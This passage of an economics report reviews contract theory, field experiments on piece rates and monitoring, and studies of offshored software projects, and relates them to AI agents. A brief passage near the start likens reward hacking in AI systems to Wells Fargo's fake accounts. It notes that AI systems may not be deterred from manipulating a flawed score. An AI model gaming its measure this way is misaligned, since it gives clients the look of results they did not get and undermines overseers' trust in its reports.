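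Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the sales goals got tougher, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts but paid $185 million in penalties. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and the damage to the bank's reputation was even greater.

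Reward hacking in AI systems has the same structure, with a score in place of the sales count. The model suggests that optimizing strongly for a flawed score can be worse than optimizing weakly. But its exact result depends on how strongly people are deterred from manipulating the measure, including by moral dislike, and we can't assume that an AI system is similarly deterred.

### Fixed prices and changing plans

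The shop now wants to replace its whole checkout. It can agree on a fixed price with a software firm or pay the firm's costs plus a fee. Software firms usually sell the second option as a time-and-materials contract, under which the client pays for the hours and resources used. The fixed price gives the firm a stronger reason to economize.

In the linear model, the argument against strong incentives is that they expose the contractor to risk. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, offer a different argument, inspired by the construction industry. A buyer must pay for a complete design, but if the design is incomplete, the two sides must go through an expensive renegotiation when something is missing. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers do better with fixed prices for simple projects and cost-based contracts for complex ones.

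A buyer who could foresee every problem, as Hart's power plant could not, would still leave gaps in the contract. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, eds., 1990), explain that it is often cheaper to deal with problems as they arise than to plan for all of them. Language is also ambiguous, so finer distinctions may only create more overlaps to argue about.

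Changes are especially expensive under a fixed price because by then the client has lost its choice of supplier. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) describes how many firms may bid for a job, but the client comes to depend on the winner once that firm has acquired knowledge or equipment specific to the work. If the shop discovers halfway through that it forgot about gift cards, the firm can refuse to do more than the contract requires unless the shop pays a high price, because a new firm would have to learn the code first. Under a cost-based contract, the firm does the extra work and bills for it.

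The choice depends on complexity, as some invented figures show. Suppose that under a fixed price, each dollar of changes costs the shop another dollar in haggling and delay, while a cost-based contract avoids the haggling but leads to $2,000 of work that isn't worth its cost. For a simple job, a full design costs $300 and cuts changes from the $1,000 expected with a rough design to $200. For a complex job, a full design costs $2,500 and cuts changes from $5,000 to $1,000.

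| Extra cost to the shop | Simple job | Complex job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, full design | 500 | 3,500 |
| Fixed price, rough design | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost-based, rough design | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The shop should choose a fixed price with a full design for the simple job and a cost-based contract with a rough design for the complex one. A more detailed specification is not always worth its cost.

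The assumed dollar of haggling is within the range economists have estimated for road building. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis found in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts averaged about 10 percent of the winning bid. *Auctions versus negotiations* reports their later estimate for California highways, which was between 55 cents and about two dollars for every dollar of change. Even at 55 cents, the cost-based contract would be cheapest for the complex job. Software may be quite different from roads, so records of software contracts provide a more direct test.

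This theory combines two difficulties that matter differently for AI agents. Working out what one wants takes a lot of effort whoever does the job. Haggling over changes happens only when the supplier can hold out for more money, but a shop that pays an AI agent's provider by use can usually revise its order and rerun the job without anyone's consent.

### When future business keeps a contractor honest

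None of these contracts helps much if the client can see bad work but can't prove it. The client can still threaten not to order again. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, uses a model by Jean Tirole to show when this threat is enough.

Suppose a contractor spends an amount G to do a job well and nothing to do it badly, and the client pays a price p either way. After each job, the relationship ends for outside reasons with probability λ. The client keeps ordering as long as the work is good and never pays the contractor again after a bad job. A contractor who cheats therefore gets p once. An honest one earns p − G per job, and can expect 1/λ jobs on average, including the present one. Honesty pays if

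(p − G)/λ ≥ p

The price must therefore be at least G/(1 − λ). The client won't pay more than H, the value of the work to it, so no price works unless λ ≤ 1 − G/H. If good work costs $60 to do and is worth $100 to the client, λ must not exceed 0.4.

| Chance that a job is the last (λ) | Expected number of jobs | Lowest price that keeps the contractor honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | $66.67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | $75 |
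| 0.4 | 2.5 | $100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $120, more than the work is worth |

The price must exceed the cost of good work, because a contractor who earns no profit loses nothing when the client leaves. A client that bargains the price down to that cost, $60, removes the contractor's only reason to be honest. The limit on λ is also lower if the client has a good alternative. If the shop could gain $15 by ordering something simpler whose quality doesn't matter, it would pay at most $85 for the better work, and λ could not exceed about 0.29.

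The condition assumes that the client notices every bad job before it orders again. If the client instead notices a bad job with probability q, the profit per job must be at least Gλ/((1 − λ)q), because cheating once still saves the contractor G but puts its future profits at risk only if the client notices. When λ is 0.1 and the client notices every bad job, a profit of $6.67 per job is enough. If it notices one in five, the contractor needs $33.33, which raises the price to $93.33. If it notices fewer than one in six, no price up to $100 will keep the contractor honest, so a client that relies on repeat business still has to measure quality.

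The incentive from repeat work also depends on an uncertain ending. If both sides know which job will be the last, the contractor has no reason to do that one well. The client expects this and won't pay for good work on it, so the contractor has no reason to do the previous job well either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

Clients also can't tell which new contractors are honest, which always do bad work, and which do whatever pays best. In Olken's account, the client can screen them by paying nothing for the first order. Those who expect to stay accept the loss and recover it through higher prices later. A scandal can also damage the reputation of a whole group of sellers. If clients can't easily learn who did what, an honest newcomer looks like all the others and may never get the chance to prove himself.

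### What the results assume about the contractor

Fear of risk is the easiest of these assumptions to drop. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews six newer models of incentives that all leave it out, and Holmström and Milgrom note that errors in measurement can do harm even when nobody minds risk. The desire for pay is much harder to drop, since a payment scheme can't influence a contractor who doesn't care about being paid. With an AI agent, the provider is the one who wants the money, and its "effort" is what it spends on computing, testing and improving the system.

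| Result | Dislikes effort or expense | Wants pay | Fears risk | Cares about future business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only a share of a noisy output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base pay on any free signal that reveals more about effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay a flat fee when care is essential but unmeasured | Only beyond the work done unprompted | Yes | No | No |
| Weaken the reward when the measure counts useless work | Yes | Yes | No | No |
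| Use fixed prices for simple jobs and cost-based pay for complex ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rely on repeat business when bad work is hard to prove | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

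## Field experiments on piece rates and monitoring

The theory of hidden effort predicts that people work harder when their pay depends on output, and that they neglect whatever the client doesn't measure. Economists have tested both predictions in ordinary workplaces by changing how employers pay people or check their work. In the most convincing studies, researchers randomly choose whose pay or supervision changes, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

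### Harder work and better workers at Safelite

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000), the best-known study, had no random assignment. It examined Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, which paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half, its new management moved them to a piece rate, a fixed payment for each unit of output. Installers earned an average of $20 per window, and Safelite topped up the pay of anyone who would otherwise have made less than about $11 an hour. The study found that output per worker rose by 44 percent and that profits rose too.

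Lazear's 1996 working paper, an earlier version of the article, shows how he separated harder work from a change in the workforce. He had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. He first compared output under the two pay systems, adjusting for the month and year because storms and heavy driving break more glass. He then compared each installer only with himself. The logarithm of output rose by 0.36 in the first comparison and 0.20 in the second, which means increases of about 43 and 22 percent. (The working paper calls them 36 and 20 percent, a common shortcut that understates large changes.)

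About half of the gain therefore came from the same people installing more windows. Some of the rest came from a change in who worked there. Hourly pay hadn't rewarded installers for speed, and after the switch to piece rates, turnover rose for everyone except the most productive. The piece rate reduced adverse selection as well as moral hazard. Safelite didn't have to identify the best installers, because they had the most to gain by staying.

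Safelite did not assign piece rates at random, so other changes could explain part of the result. The new managers had altered other things before they introduced piece rates, and they began with the areas where wages were lowest. The switch was gradual, so in most months some installers were on each system, which helps separate the effect of piece rates from that of other changes. Lazear also found that the gain grew the longer an installer had been on piece rates, which makes brief enthusiasm for a new system an unlikely explanation. But slow installers were leaving throughout, which may account for some of that growth.

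An installer on a piece rate has a reason to rush. Safelite dealt with this by making him redo any faulty job on his own time and pay for the replacement glass before he got more paid work. In another version, a randomly chosen worker at the same shop had to do the repair, also unpaid. Everyone knew who had done the original job, and colleagues pressured an installer who caused too many repairs to improve or quit.

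These rules work because a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, the company knows who fitted it, and redoing it takes somebody's time. An installer averaged 3.2 windows in an eight-hour day, so if he had to repeat a job, he lost about two and a half hours and had to pay for the glass. The same rule would hardly discourage careless work by a supplier that could redo a job for $5. It also wouldn't help with the online shop's refund fault, because no customer would report it.

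Safelite could count windows cheaply because it already had a computer system for tracking its stock. Lazear suggests that for firms that still pay by the hour, measuring output would probably cost more than piece rates would gain, and he doubts that piece rates would work as well for managerial and professional jobs.

### A randomized test with tree planters

*Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) assigned the method of pay at random, which removed the main weakness of the Safelite study. Shearer worked with a firm in British Columbia that replants logged forests and normally pays its planters by the tree. Nine men, chosen at random from the firm, planted for some days on a piece rate and for an equal number on a fixed daily wage. They didn't know about the experiment, and the firm told them it had not yet agreed on a price per tree for some of the land.

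Over 120 days of individual work, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on the piece rate and 1,037 on the fixed wage. After allowing for differences between plots, Shearer estimated the gain at about 20 percent, very close to the gain for the same installer at Safelite. The gain ranged from 8 percent on one plot to 31 percent on another. One planter averaged 407 more trees a day on the piece rate, and another averaged 15 more.

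The employer gains much less than 20 percent from piece rates. During the experiment, the firm paid 18.6 cents in wages per tree under the piece rate and 21.4 cents under the fixed wage. But the men on fixed wages were earning nearly their usual pay for easier work, and a firm that always paid fixed wages could offer less. Shearer estimated that its wage cost per tree would then be only 2.7 percent higher than under piece rates. An employer that had to spend more than that on counting trees and setting the rate for each plot would do better with a fixed wage.

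Planting quality was the same under both systems. This is only weak evidence that piece rates do not reduce quality, because the firm checked the planting throughout and had roughly one monitor for every ten workers. To find out what happens to quality without monitoring, researchers need to measure something that workers believe nobody is checking.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment at five electronics and clock factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. They chose simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarm devices, in which managers counted each worker's output. The factories normally checked the quality of at most 5 percent of the units and kept no record of who had made them. During the experiment, hired inspectors secretly examined every unit and recorded who had made it.

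The 126 workers first worked as usual for about a day. Half of them then got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24 percent above normal output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped the next day, so the researchers could compare each worker with and without the bonus.

| | Change in hourly output | Defects per 1,000 possible |
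|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | | 9 |
| Encouraging letter only | +9.4% | 12 |
| Bonus | +25.6% | 16 |

The letter alone raised output by 9.4 percent. Comparing the bonus only with usual conditions would have included that rise in the estimated effect of the money. The bonus raised output by 16.2 percentage points more than the letter did, which is a better estimate of what the bonus achieved.

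Defects rose, as multitask theory predicts, though the size of the increase is uncertain. In the raw averages, workers made a third more defects with the bonus than with the letter, a difference that chance alone would produce about 6 percent of the time. The headline estimate is much larger, at 72.4 percent, and comes from comparing the logarithm of each worker's defect rate across conditions. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the choice of number doesn't affect the result. But this method gives great weight to the step from no defects to one, so the raw averages are a better guide to how many bad units a customer would receive.

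Output net of defects still rose. The bonus would benefit a factory that loses little from a badly packed clock, but it might not benefit one where a defect costs far more than a finished unit earns.

The response depended strongly on how the factory already paid its workers. Among hourly workers, the bonus raised output by 29 percent more than the letter did, and the defect rate rose by 97 percent. Among piece-rate workers, it raised output by only 3.7 percent, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same pattern in the published article. The researchers did not assign these pay systems at random, and the factories made different products, so something other than pay may explain part of the contrast.

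Quality can be a problem even with workers who are used to piece rates. In the model that Hong and colleagues use, these workers have already shifted effort from quality to quantity, so they have less left to shift when they are offered a bonus.

### What workers believe about inspection

Other experiments fit multitask theory less well. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List, in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2012), found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage, the opposite of what the simplest reading of the theory predicts.

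Al-Ubaydli and his coauthors suggest that they got this result because their workers had just been hired and couldn't tell how closely the employer would check their work. An employer that offers a piece rate must be able to count output, and a new worker may reasonably suspect that it can judge quality too, so the offer works partly as a warning against careless work. The Fujian workers, by contrast, knew from experience that inspectors saw few units and couldn't trace a defect to anyone.

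Hong and colleagues describe two comparisons that support this account. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and they found no loss of quality. In the other, an economics journal paid its referees to send in reports on time. The referees became faster, and their signed recommendations to the editor were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. In both cases, people kept up the quality of work they expected others to trace to them, even though they weren't paid for quality.

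Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, hired day laborers in rural Malawi at piece rates and randomly assigned some of them to strict quality checks. The checks improved the quality of the work but somewhat reduced the quantity. A client that inspects closely should therefore expect to receive less work for the same money, or to wait longer for it.

A client can thus pay for quantity without losing quality if the contractor believes that someone will find bad work and trace it back to them. That belief lasts only if it is roughly true, since the Fujian workers had learned how rarely anyone checked. It also influences only people who have something to lose, and researchers need to test separately whether it changes an AI agent's work in the same way.

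### Fewer checks at a call center

If people behave well only because they expect a check, fewer checks should make all of them behave worse. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) tested this prediction at an American telemarketing company in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. There, 768 employees phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit organization, according to *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. Callers earned more if they obtained more pledges, so they could gain by reporting false ones. The company phoned back some of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how much of this checking the callers could observe, and separately measured how many of the reported pledges were false.

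Some employees cheated much more when checks seemed to become rarer, but many didn't change their behavior. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, says in its summary that those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. It puts the difference between the two groups' responses at 78 percent, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

The random variation shows that less monitoring caused more cheating. It doesn't show that good treatment prevents cheating, because nobody assigned the employees' opinions of the company at random. Resentment may lead people to cheat, but people who cheat may also tell themselves that the company deserves it.

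A client cannot tell honest callers from opportunistic ones until the checks stop. A company that checks everyone spends most of its effort on people who would have behaved anyway, and monitoring may also hurt their morale, according to *MIT Sloan Management Review*. The standard model, in which everyone shirks when they benefit from it, does not account for the honest callers.

The way workers are paid can lead them to cheat, and the client then has to watch for it. In another call-center experiment, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List examined more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers. Some earned a fixed wage, while others were paid based on their performance relative to their colleagues. The competition raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and to workers sabotaging each other. Relative pay can reward a caller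 for making a colleague do worse, which a plain piece rate does not.

### Who hires the inspector

The client in these studies could trust its own inspectors, but many clients rely on reports by outside inspectors, whom the inspected firm often chooses and pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors' reports went to the regulator.

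Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a largely corrupted auditing system. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit when 59 percent actually were.

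The regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but only 7 were reported as over it. If all 7 were in fact over the limit, then so were 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56 percent chance of breaking the rule, compared with 59 percent for a plant picked at random.

In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received false reports of compliance. The plants then polluted less, since they had had little reason to pay for cleaning up when they could get a good report without it.

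The auditors faced these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. An auditor chosen at random no longer needs to please the plant, but he might still skip the visit and invent the numbers. Repeating some of the measurements discourages that if the people who repeat them are also independent of the plant and a dishonest auditor stands to lose future work.

The same conflict of interest arises whenever a supplier pays for the certificate that its customers rely on. A client that wants an independent test of delivered software has good reason to choose the tester itself, even if the supplier bears the cost through a lower price.

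### Jobs that take minutes and jobs that take months

Random assignment makes these studies strong evidence that pay and inspection change how people work, and in Fujian the change appeared within a day. But the studies covered only short, familiar jobs. A tree took a planter around half a minute, and even a windshield took only a few hours. The employers knew what a normal day's output looked like, so the Fujian researchers could set a target that was difficult but within reach. No such norm exists for software that nobody has built before.

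The experiments also depended on faults that an inspector could find immediately, such as a missing label or a pledge that the donor denied making. If a job's worst faults appear only a year later, a three-day experiment will miss them, and so will a client that bases pay on what it can count at delivery.

Some of the remedies become harder to apply as jobs get longer. Safelite could insist that an installer redo a windshield because he lost only a few hours and the price of the glass. A small software firm that had to repeat six months of work without pay might go bankrupt or refuse, and the client would again have to prove a breach in court. Random checks also become somewhat less effective, because a contractor who delivers one large system a year gives the client few finished jobs to sample.

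Researchers would also struggle to run a randomized trial on large software projects, because clients rarely buy the same system twice and few would agree to payment terms chosen at random. Most of the evidence on large software contracts therefore comes from case studies, surveys and companies' records of their own projects.

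## Case studies and surveys of offshored software costs

A client that sends software work abroad pays more than the contractor's bill, because its own employees spend time writing specifications, explaining the business, answering questions and checking the finished work. In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) call this additional spending the client's extra costs and ask why they are much higher in some projects than in others.

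About half of offshore projects save nothing or cost more than before, according to two reports from 2004, one by J. Schaaf of Deutsche Bank Research and one by Phillip Hatch, president of the American consulting firm Ventoro. Hatch polled 5,231 executives and 303 offshore contractors, according to SourcingMag. *Offshore Outsource Savings Can Be Elusive, Survey Shows* (Pallatto, 2005) reports that 28 percent of the projects in Hatch's survey raised costs and another 25 percent brought no significant savings. The average saving was just under 10 percent, while many companies had assumed 35 to 40 percent or more.

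Hatch's firm sold advice on offshoring, so it stood to gain from his conclusion that well-managed projects could save 30 percent. His figures also depend on what executives chose to tell him. But IT World Canada reports that one in three had acted on their disappointment, moving work back onshore because of performance problems.

### Six projects at one German bank

Dibbern and colleagues studied six projects that a large German bank had sent to contractors in India. Three developed software and three maintained existing systems. All were similar in size and began at about the same time. Two senior managers at the bank helped choose the six to include both expensive and cheap projects. The researchers held 27 interviews, most about two hours long, with people at the bank and the contractors.

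The study divides extra costs into four kinds. Specification and design costs arise when the client works out what the software must do and how its parts should fit together. Knowledge transfer costs come from teaching the contractor's staff about the client's business and systems. Control costs come from making sure the contractor delivers what the client wanted, by testing the software or watching how people work. Coordination costs come from dividing up the work and linking the people on both sides. The study leaves out the cost of finding a contractor and negotiating the contract, so the bank's full cost was higher.

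The table gives the researchers' ratings, with their code names for the projects in brackets. Client-specific knowledge means knowledge of the bank's procedures and systems, as opposed to general programming skill.

| Project | Contract | Client-specific knowledge needed | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system (FRONTEND) | Fixed price | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments (CORPORATEPAY) | Fixed price | High | High |
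| Maintaining an old payment platform (INTERCHANGE) | Fixed price | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a customized payment package (SUBSIDPAY) | Fixed price | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining two systems for corporate customers (CORPACCESS) | Time and materials | Medium | Low |
| Building a web portal for market information (WEBPORT) | Fixed price | Low to medium | Low to medium |

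The account system shows why this knowledge matters. The bank had built it up over almost 30 years, only a few people understood it, and it contained business rules that the business unit itself no longer knew about. Managers had hoped that the contractor could recover these rules by running its own analysis tools on the old code, but the bank's staff had to explain them. The plan assumed that the contractor would do 60 percent of the work, but according to one manager, it did only 30 percent. The bank's staff even programmed their own solution to check whether the contractor's was right, which meant paying for much of the job twice.

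The bank let the contractor analyze the requirements for the billing system and did not check the resulting design closely. Bank staff later inspected the specifications and found many gaps. The bank then took back every task except programming. The project manager needed three more people to coordinate the contractor's staff in Germany, and estimated the cost at 600,000 euros.

The web portal was also new software, but it caused much less trouble. Its programmers needed only a basic idea of the data on the screen and didn't have to know how the bank calculated it. The cheapest project, maintenance for corporate customers, required more knowledge of the bank than the portal did, but the contractor's project leader and a colleague had already worked for the bank and knew its systems.

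That project was also the only one with a time-and-materials contract and the only one whose quality satisfied the bank. The contract may have helped, but the experienced staff and routine work may have too. The bank bought its most complicated project at a fixed price, the opposite of what Bajari and Tadelis recommend. Six projects at one bank are too few to estimate how much that choice cost.

Nobody at the bank had recorded the hours its employees spent on these projects, so two of the researchers rated the extra costs from the interviews and checked the ratings by counting remarks about such costs. The two most expensive projects produced 6.5 remarks per bank employee interviewed, and the cheapest produced 3. The counts don't match the ratings for the projects in the middle, where the portal drew more remarks per person than the old payment platform. The ratings of client-specific knowledge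 came from the same interviews, so an employee who found a project exhausting could have raised both the knowledge and cost ratings. The contrast between the account system and the cheapest project is more reliable than the exact order of the six projects.

### Extra costs without bad faith

Economists in Williamson's tradition would expect high control costs in a project like the account system. The contractor must learn things that are useless with any other client, so it is tempted to skimp on learning them, and the client must watch it more closely. These economists call such skimping opportunism, or taking advantage of a partner by guile. According to a rival theory, the knowledge-based view of the firm, the costs would arise even with an honest contractor, because it still wouldn't know what the client knows.

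Dibbern and colleagues tested both explanations and found much more support for missing knowledge than for cheating. The bank's employees described the contractors' staff as highly motivated and willing to learn, even on the two most expensive projects. The software still fell short because the contractors' programmers had not understood what the bank needed. The bank spent more than planned on finding errors, mostly to make up for this missing knowledge rather than to guard against cheating.

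The exception was staffing. Many of the contractors' programmers came straight from university, and some left or moved to other clients as soon as the bank had trained them. The contractor for the customized payment package openly said that it started with experienced people and later replaced them with less experienced ones. Dibbern and colleagues regard this as possible opportunism, because the contractors should have disclosed their staffing problems before signing. The manager of the old payment platform responded by reading the CV of almost every proposed team member.

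Interviews are a weak way to detect opportunism, since a contractor that skimps will try to hide it. The researchers noticed that the contractors' employees were more guarded than the bank's. Five of the six contracts had a fixed price, so the contractor saved money whenever the bank's staff took over some of its work. The contractors may therefore have exaggerated how much help they needed.

Even so, better incentives could not have removed the largest costs. The programmers in India were already trying, and neither a bonus nor the threat of losing future orders would have enabled them to guess a rule that the bank itself had forgotten. These costs depend on what a supplier knows about the client, so they can arise even when the supplier has no interest in pay or leisure.

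### Expected and achieved savings

Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*, looked for similar problems in many more companies. They used surveys by the Offshoring Research Network, an international group of researchers. The surveys covered 531 cases in which 183 American and European companies had moved work abroad. About half of the work went to outside contractors and the rest to the companies' own foreign units. IT services made up 22 percent of the cases and call centers 17 percent, so the results are not specific to software.

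Each company reported the savings it had expected and those it had achieved, both as a percentage of total costs. A company that expected to save 30 percent and saved 20 had a gap of 10 percentage points. Larsen and colleagues dropped the few cases that turned out better than expected. Of the rest, 52 percent had no gap, 27 percent had a gap of up to 10 points, and 21 percent had a larger one. The average gap was 6.7 points, or about 14 among the companies that had one.

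The average gap between expected and achieved savings was 7.9 points for work sent to contractors and 5.3 for work sent to a company's own units. Achieved savings were about the same in both groups, but companies that used contractors had expected more.

The survey can show which clients misjudged their costs, but not which had the highest extra costs. A client that budgets for a lot of explaining and checking, and then does it, has high extra costs but no gap between expected and actual costs.

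Larsen and colleagues tested whether complexity made misjudgments larger. They measured task complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, and separately measured how widely a company had spread its offshored work across countries, services and employees. They also tested whether two things might help a company cope. One was its years of offshoring experience. The other was how important the company rated redesigning its business processes as a reason for offshoring, also from 1 to 5, which they took as a sign that managers had thought about how the whole organization would fit together afterwards.

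| Estimated effect on the gap, in percentage points | Own foreign units | Outside contractors |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of task complexity | 7.46 (not significant) | 23.09 |
| Change in that effect per point of attention to redesign | 0.60 (not significant) | −2.80 |
| Change in that effect per year of experience | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.45 (weak evidence) |
| One more unit of spread | 2.14 | 0.10 (not significant) |
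| Change in that effect per point of attention to redesign | −0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Change in that effect per year of experience | −0.06 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The figure of 23.09 applies only to a company with no experience and a redesign score of zero, which the scale doesn't allow. For a more typical client, with four years of experience and a redesign score of 3, one more point of complexity adds 23.09 − 8.40 − 1.80, or about 13 points, to the gap. It adds about 7 points for a client with the same experience and a redesign score of 5, and about 8 for a client with fourteen years of experience and a score of 3. A full point of complexity is a big difference, since the services in the survey ranged only from 2.9 to 4.5.

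These estimates are less precise than they look. Larsen and colleagues took the complexity scores from a separate survey of contractors and averaged them for each type of service, so every call center has the same score. The 278 cases of outsourced work therefore have only as many different scores as there are types of service. The estimates provide little evidence about whether complicated software projects surprise clients more than simple ones do.

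Managers also had to recall their original expectations, and disappointed managers may remember expecting less than they did. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may understate the gap for this reason. Experience and redesign were also not randomly assigned. Companies that learned little from their first attempts may have stopped offshoring, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

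Larsen (2016), in *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, surveyed Danish and Swedish companies and found that offshored activities performed worse when companies had misjudged their costs. The effect was weaker when the companies had divided the work into modules.

### When the bill almost disappears

An invented example shows how extra costs can determine whether delegation saves money. A job costs 100 in-house, and a contractor charges 50 for it. If the client also spends 35 on specifying, explaining, controlling and coordinating, it saves 15. If it spends 60, it loses 10. If an AI agent did the same job for 2 and the client's extra costs stayed the same, the client would save 63 in the first case and 38 in the second.

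| Supplier's bill | Extra costs | Total | Saving compared with 100 in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 85 | 15 |
| 50 | 60 | 110 | −10 |
| 2 | 35 | 37 | 63 |
| 2 | 60 | 62 | 38 |

If the bill is 2, the client saves money in both cases, and almost all of its spending goes to extra costs. The client now loses money by delegating only if extra costs exceed 98. This can happen with a small change to a system like the bank's, where explaining the job and checking the result may take an employee as long as making the change.

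The lower price also changes which jobs the client should delegate. At a price of 50, it should keep in-house any job whose extra costs exceed 50. At a price of 2, it should delegate many of those jobs too, and those jobs need the most explaining and checking.

### Distance, turnover and unwritten knowledge

The example assumes that an AI agent leaves the client's extra costs unchanged, but some of the bank's costs came from employing people thousands of miles away who often changed jobs. All six projects linked Germany with India, so distance alone can't explain why some cost the bank much more than others. But distance did make the difficult projects worse. On the account and billing systems, the bank's employees had to fly to India to help because phone calls and written instructions were not enough.

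In the survey by Larsen and colleagues, neither distance in miles nor a difference in language significantly affected the gap between expected and achieved savings for work sent to contractors. Cultural distance had a modest effect. The gap was larger for services closely tied to the client's own processes and smaller for standardized ones. These measures are also averages for each type of service, so they support the bank's experience but do not confirm it.

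Coordination is the cost that AI agents seem most likely to reduce. Much of what the bank spent on coordination went on hosting visitors, choosing team members and arranging passwords for new arrivals. With AI agents, nobody has to read CVs, but somebody must still divide up the work and fit the pieces together.

Turnover raised the cost of knowledge transfer because the bank had to explain the same things to each replacement. On the billing system, one key person acquired valuable knowledge and then left for good. But the account system also had high knowledge transfer costs, even though its contractor reported losing only 7 to 8 percent of its staff a year, compared with an Indian average of about 30 percent. An AI agent doesn't leave, but the client must still explain everything again for the next job unless someone stores the earlier explanations.

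Specification and design costs came mainly from the bank's unwritten knowledge. The bank's employees also blamed culture. They said the Indian programmers rarely questioned a specification or admitted that they hadn't understood it, so the bank began asking them to explain what they had heard in their own words. A contractor on the billing project saw no cultural problem, and Dibbern and colleagues warn that their German background may have influenced their reading. Inexperienced people in any country may hesitate to question a customer. Whatever the reason, a supplier that fills gaps with guesses forces the client to write more detailed instructions, as would an AI agent that guessed.

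Control costs arose partly from errors by new and inexperienced staff and partly from errors by people who didn't know the bank's rules. A client has to look for the second kind of error whoever does the work. Direct trials would be needed to measure how long people take to check an AI agent's work.

An AI agent may need less explanation than the contractors did, because it can read old code and documents quickly. But it can't tell from the code alone whether the bank still wants everything the system does. The manager of the old payment platform estimated that 60 percent of the necessary knowledge was on paper and the rest in people's heads. An AI agent could read the written part for very little money, but the bank would still have to pay its own employees to supply the rest.

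## Contract records from outsourced software projects

The German bank's employees could describe how a fixed-price project went wrong, but six projects are too few to show whether the form of contract was the cause. Other researchers have collected records of dozens or hundreds of software contracts, so they can compare fixed-price and time-and-materials projects and find out which contractors get which terms.

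### Who pays for an overrun

*Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) covers 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that write custom software. Nobody knows how difficult such a project is until the work begins, so costs often exceed the estimate. If a job estimated at $10,000 costs $13,000, the firm may have worked slowly, or the client may have explained its needs badly and then changed its mind. As Olken says in his lecture on the study, each side can blame the other, so a contract gives inadequate protection.

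*Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations* (Rathinam, 2004) counts extra costs as an overrun only if they arise while the requirements stay the same. Even a definition this careful doesn't help much, because the client and contractor often disagree about whether the requirements changed.

A client can protect itself by refusing to hire the firm again, or by insisting on a fixed price so that the firm pays for any overrun. But a fixed price puts all the risk on the firm and tempts the client to misbehave, for instance by claiming that a new feature was part of the original order. Firms therefore prefer time-and-materials contracts, and in Banerjee and Duflo's model clients agree to them only if the firm has a good reputation.

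Some invented numbers illustrate how much reputation the firm needs. A job costs $11,000 on average if the firm works carefully. A careless firm lets the cost rise to $15,000 when the client is paying, but keeps it to the same $11,000 average when it has to pay for overruns itself. Either kind of firm will do the job for a fixed price of $12,000, which includes $1,000 for taking on the risk of overruns.

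| Chance that the firm is careless | Client's average cost, time and materials | Client's cost, fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,400 | $12,000 |
| 25% | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $13,000 | $12,000 |

The client should accept a time-and-materials contract only if it thinks the chance that the firm is careless is below 25 percent. A careful but unknown firm must therefore accept fixed-price contracts, and the risk they carry, until it has convinced clients that it is careful.

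The model predicts that time-and-materials contracts will be more common between partners who have worked together before, and for firms working for their parent company. They should also be more common for older firms, because a careless firm that wins no repeat business eventually closes. Banerjee and Duflo found that both the contracts and the final outcomes after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. Both results held after they controlled for differences in projects, clients and firms.

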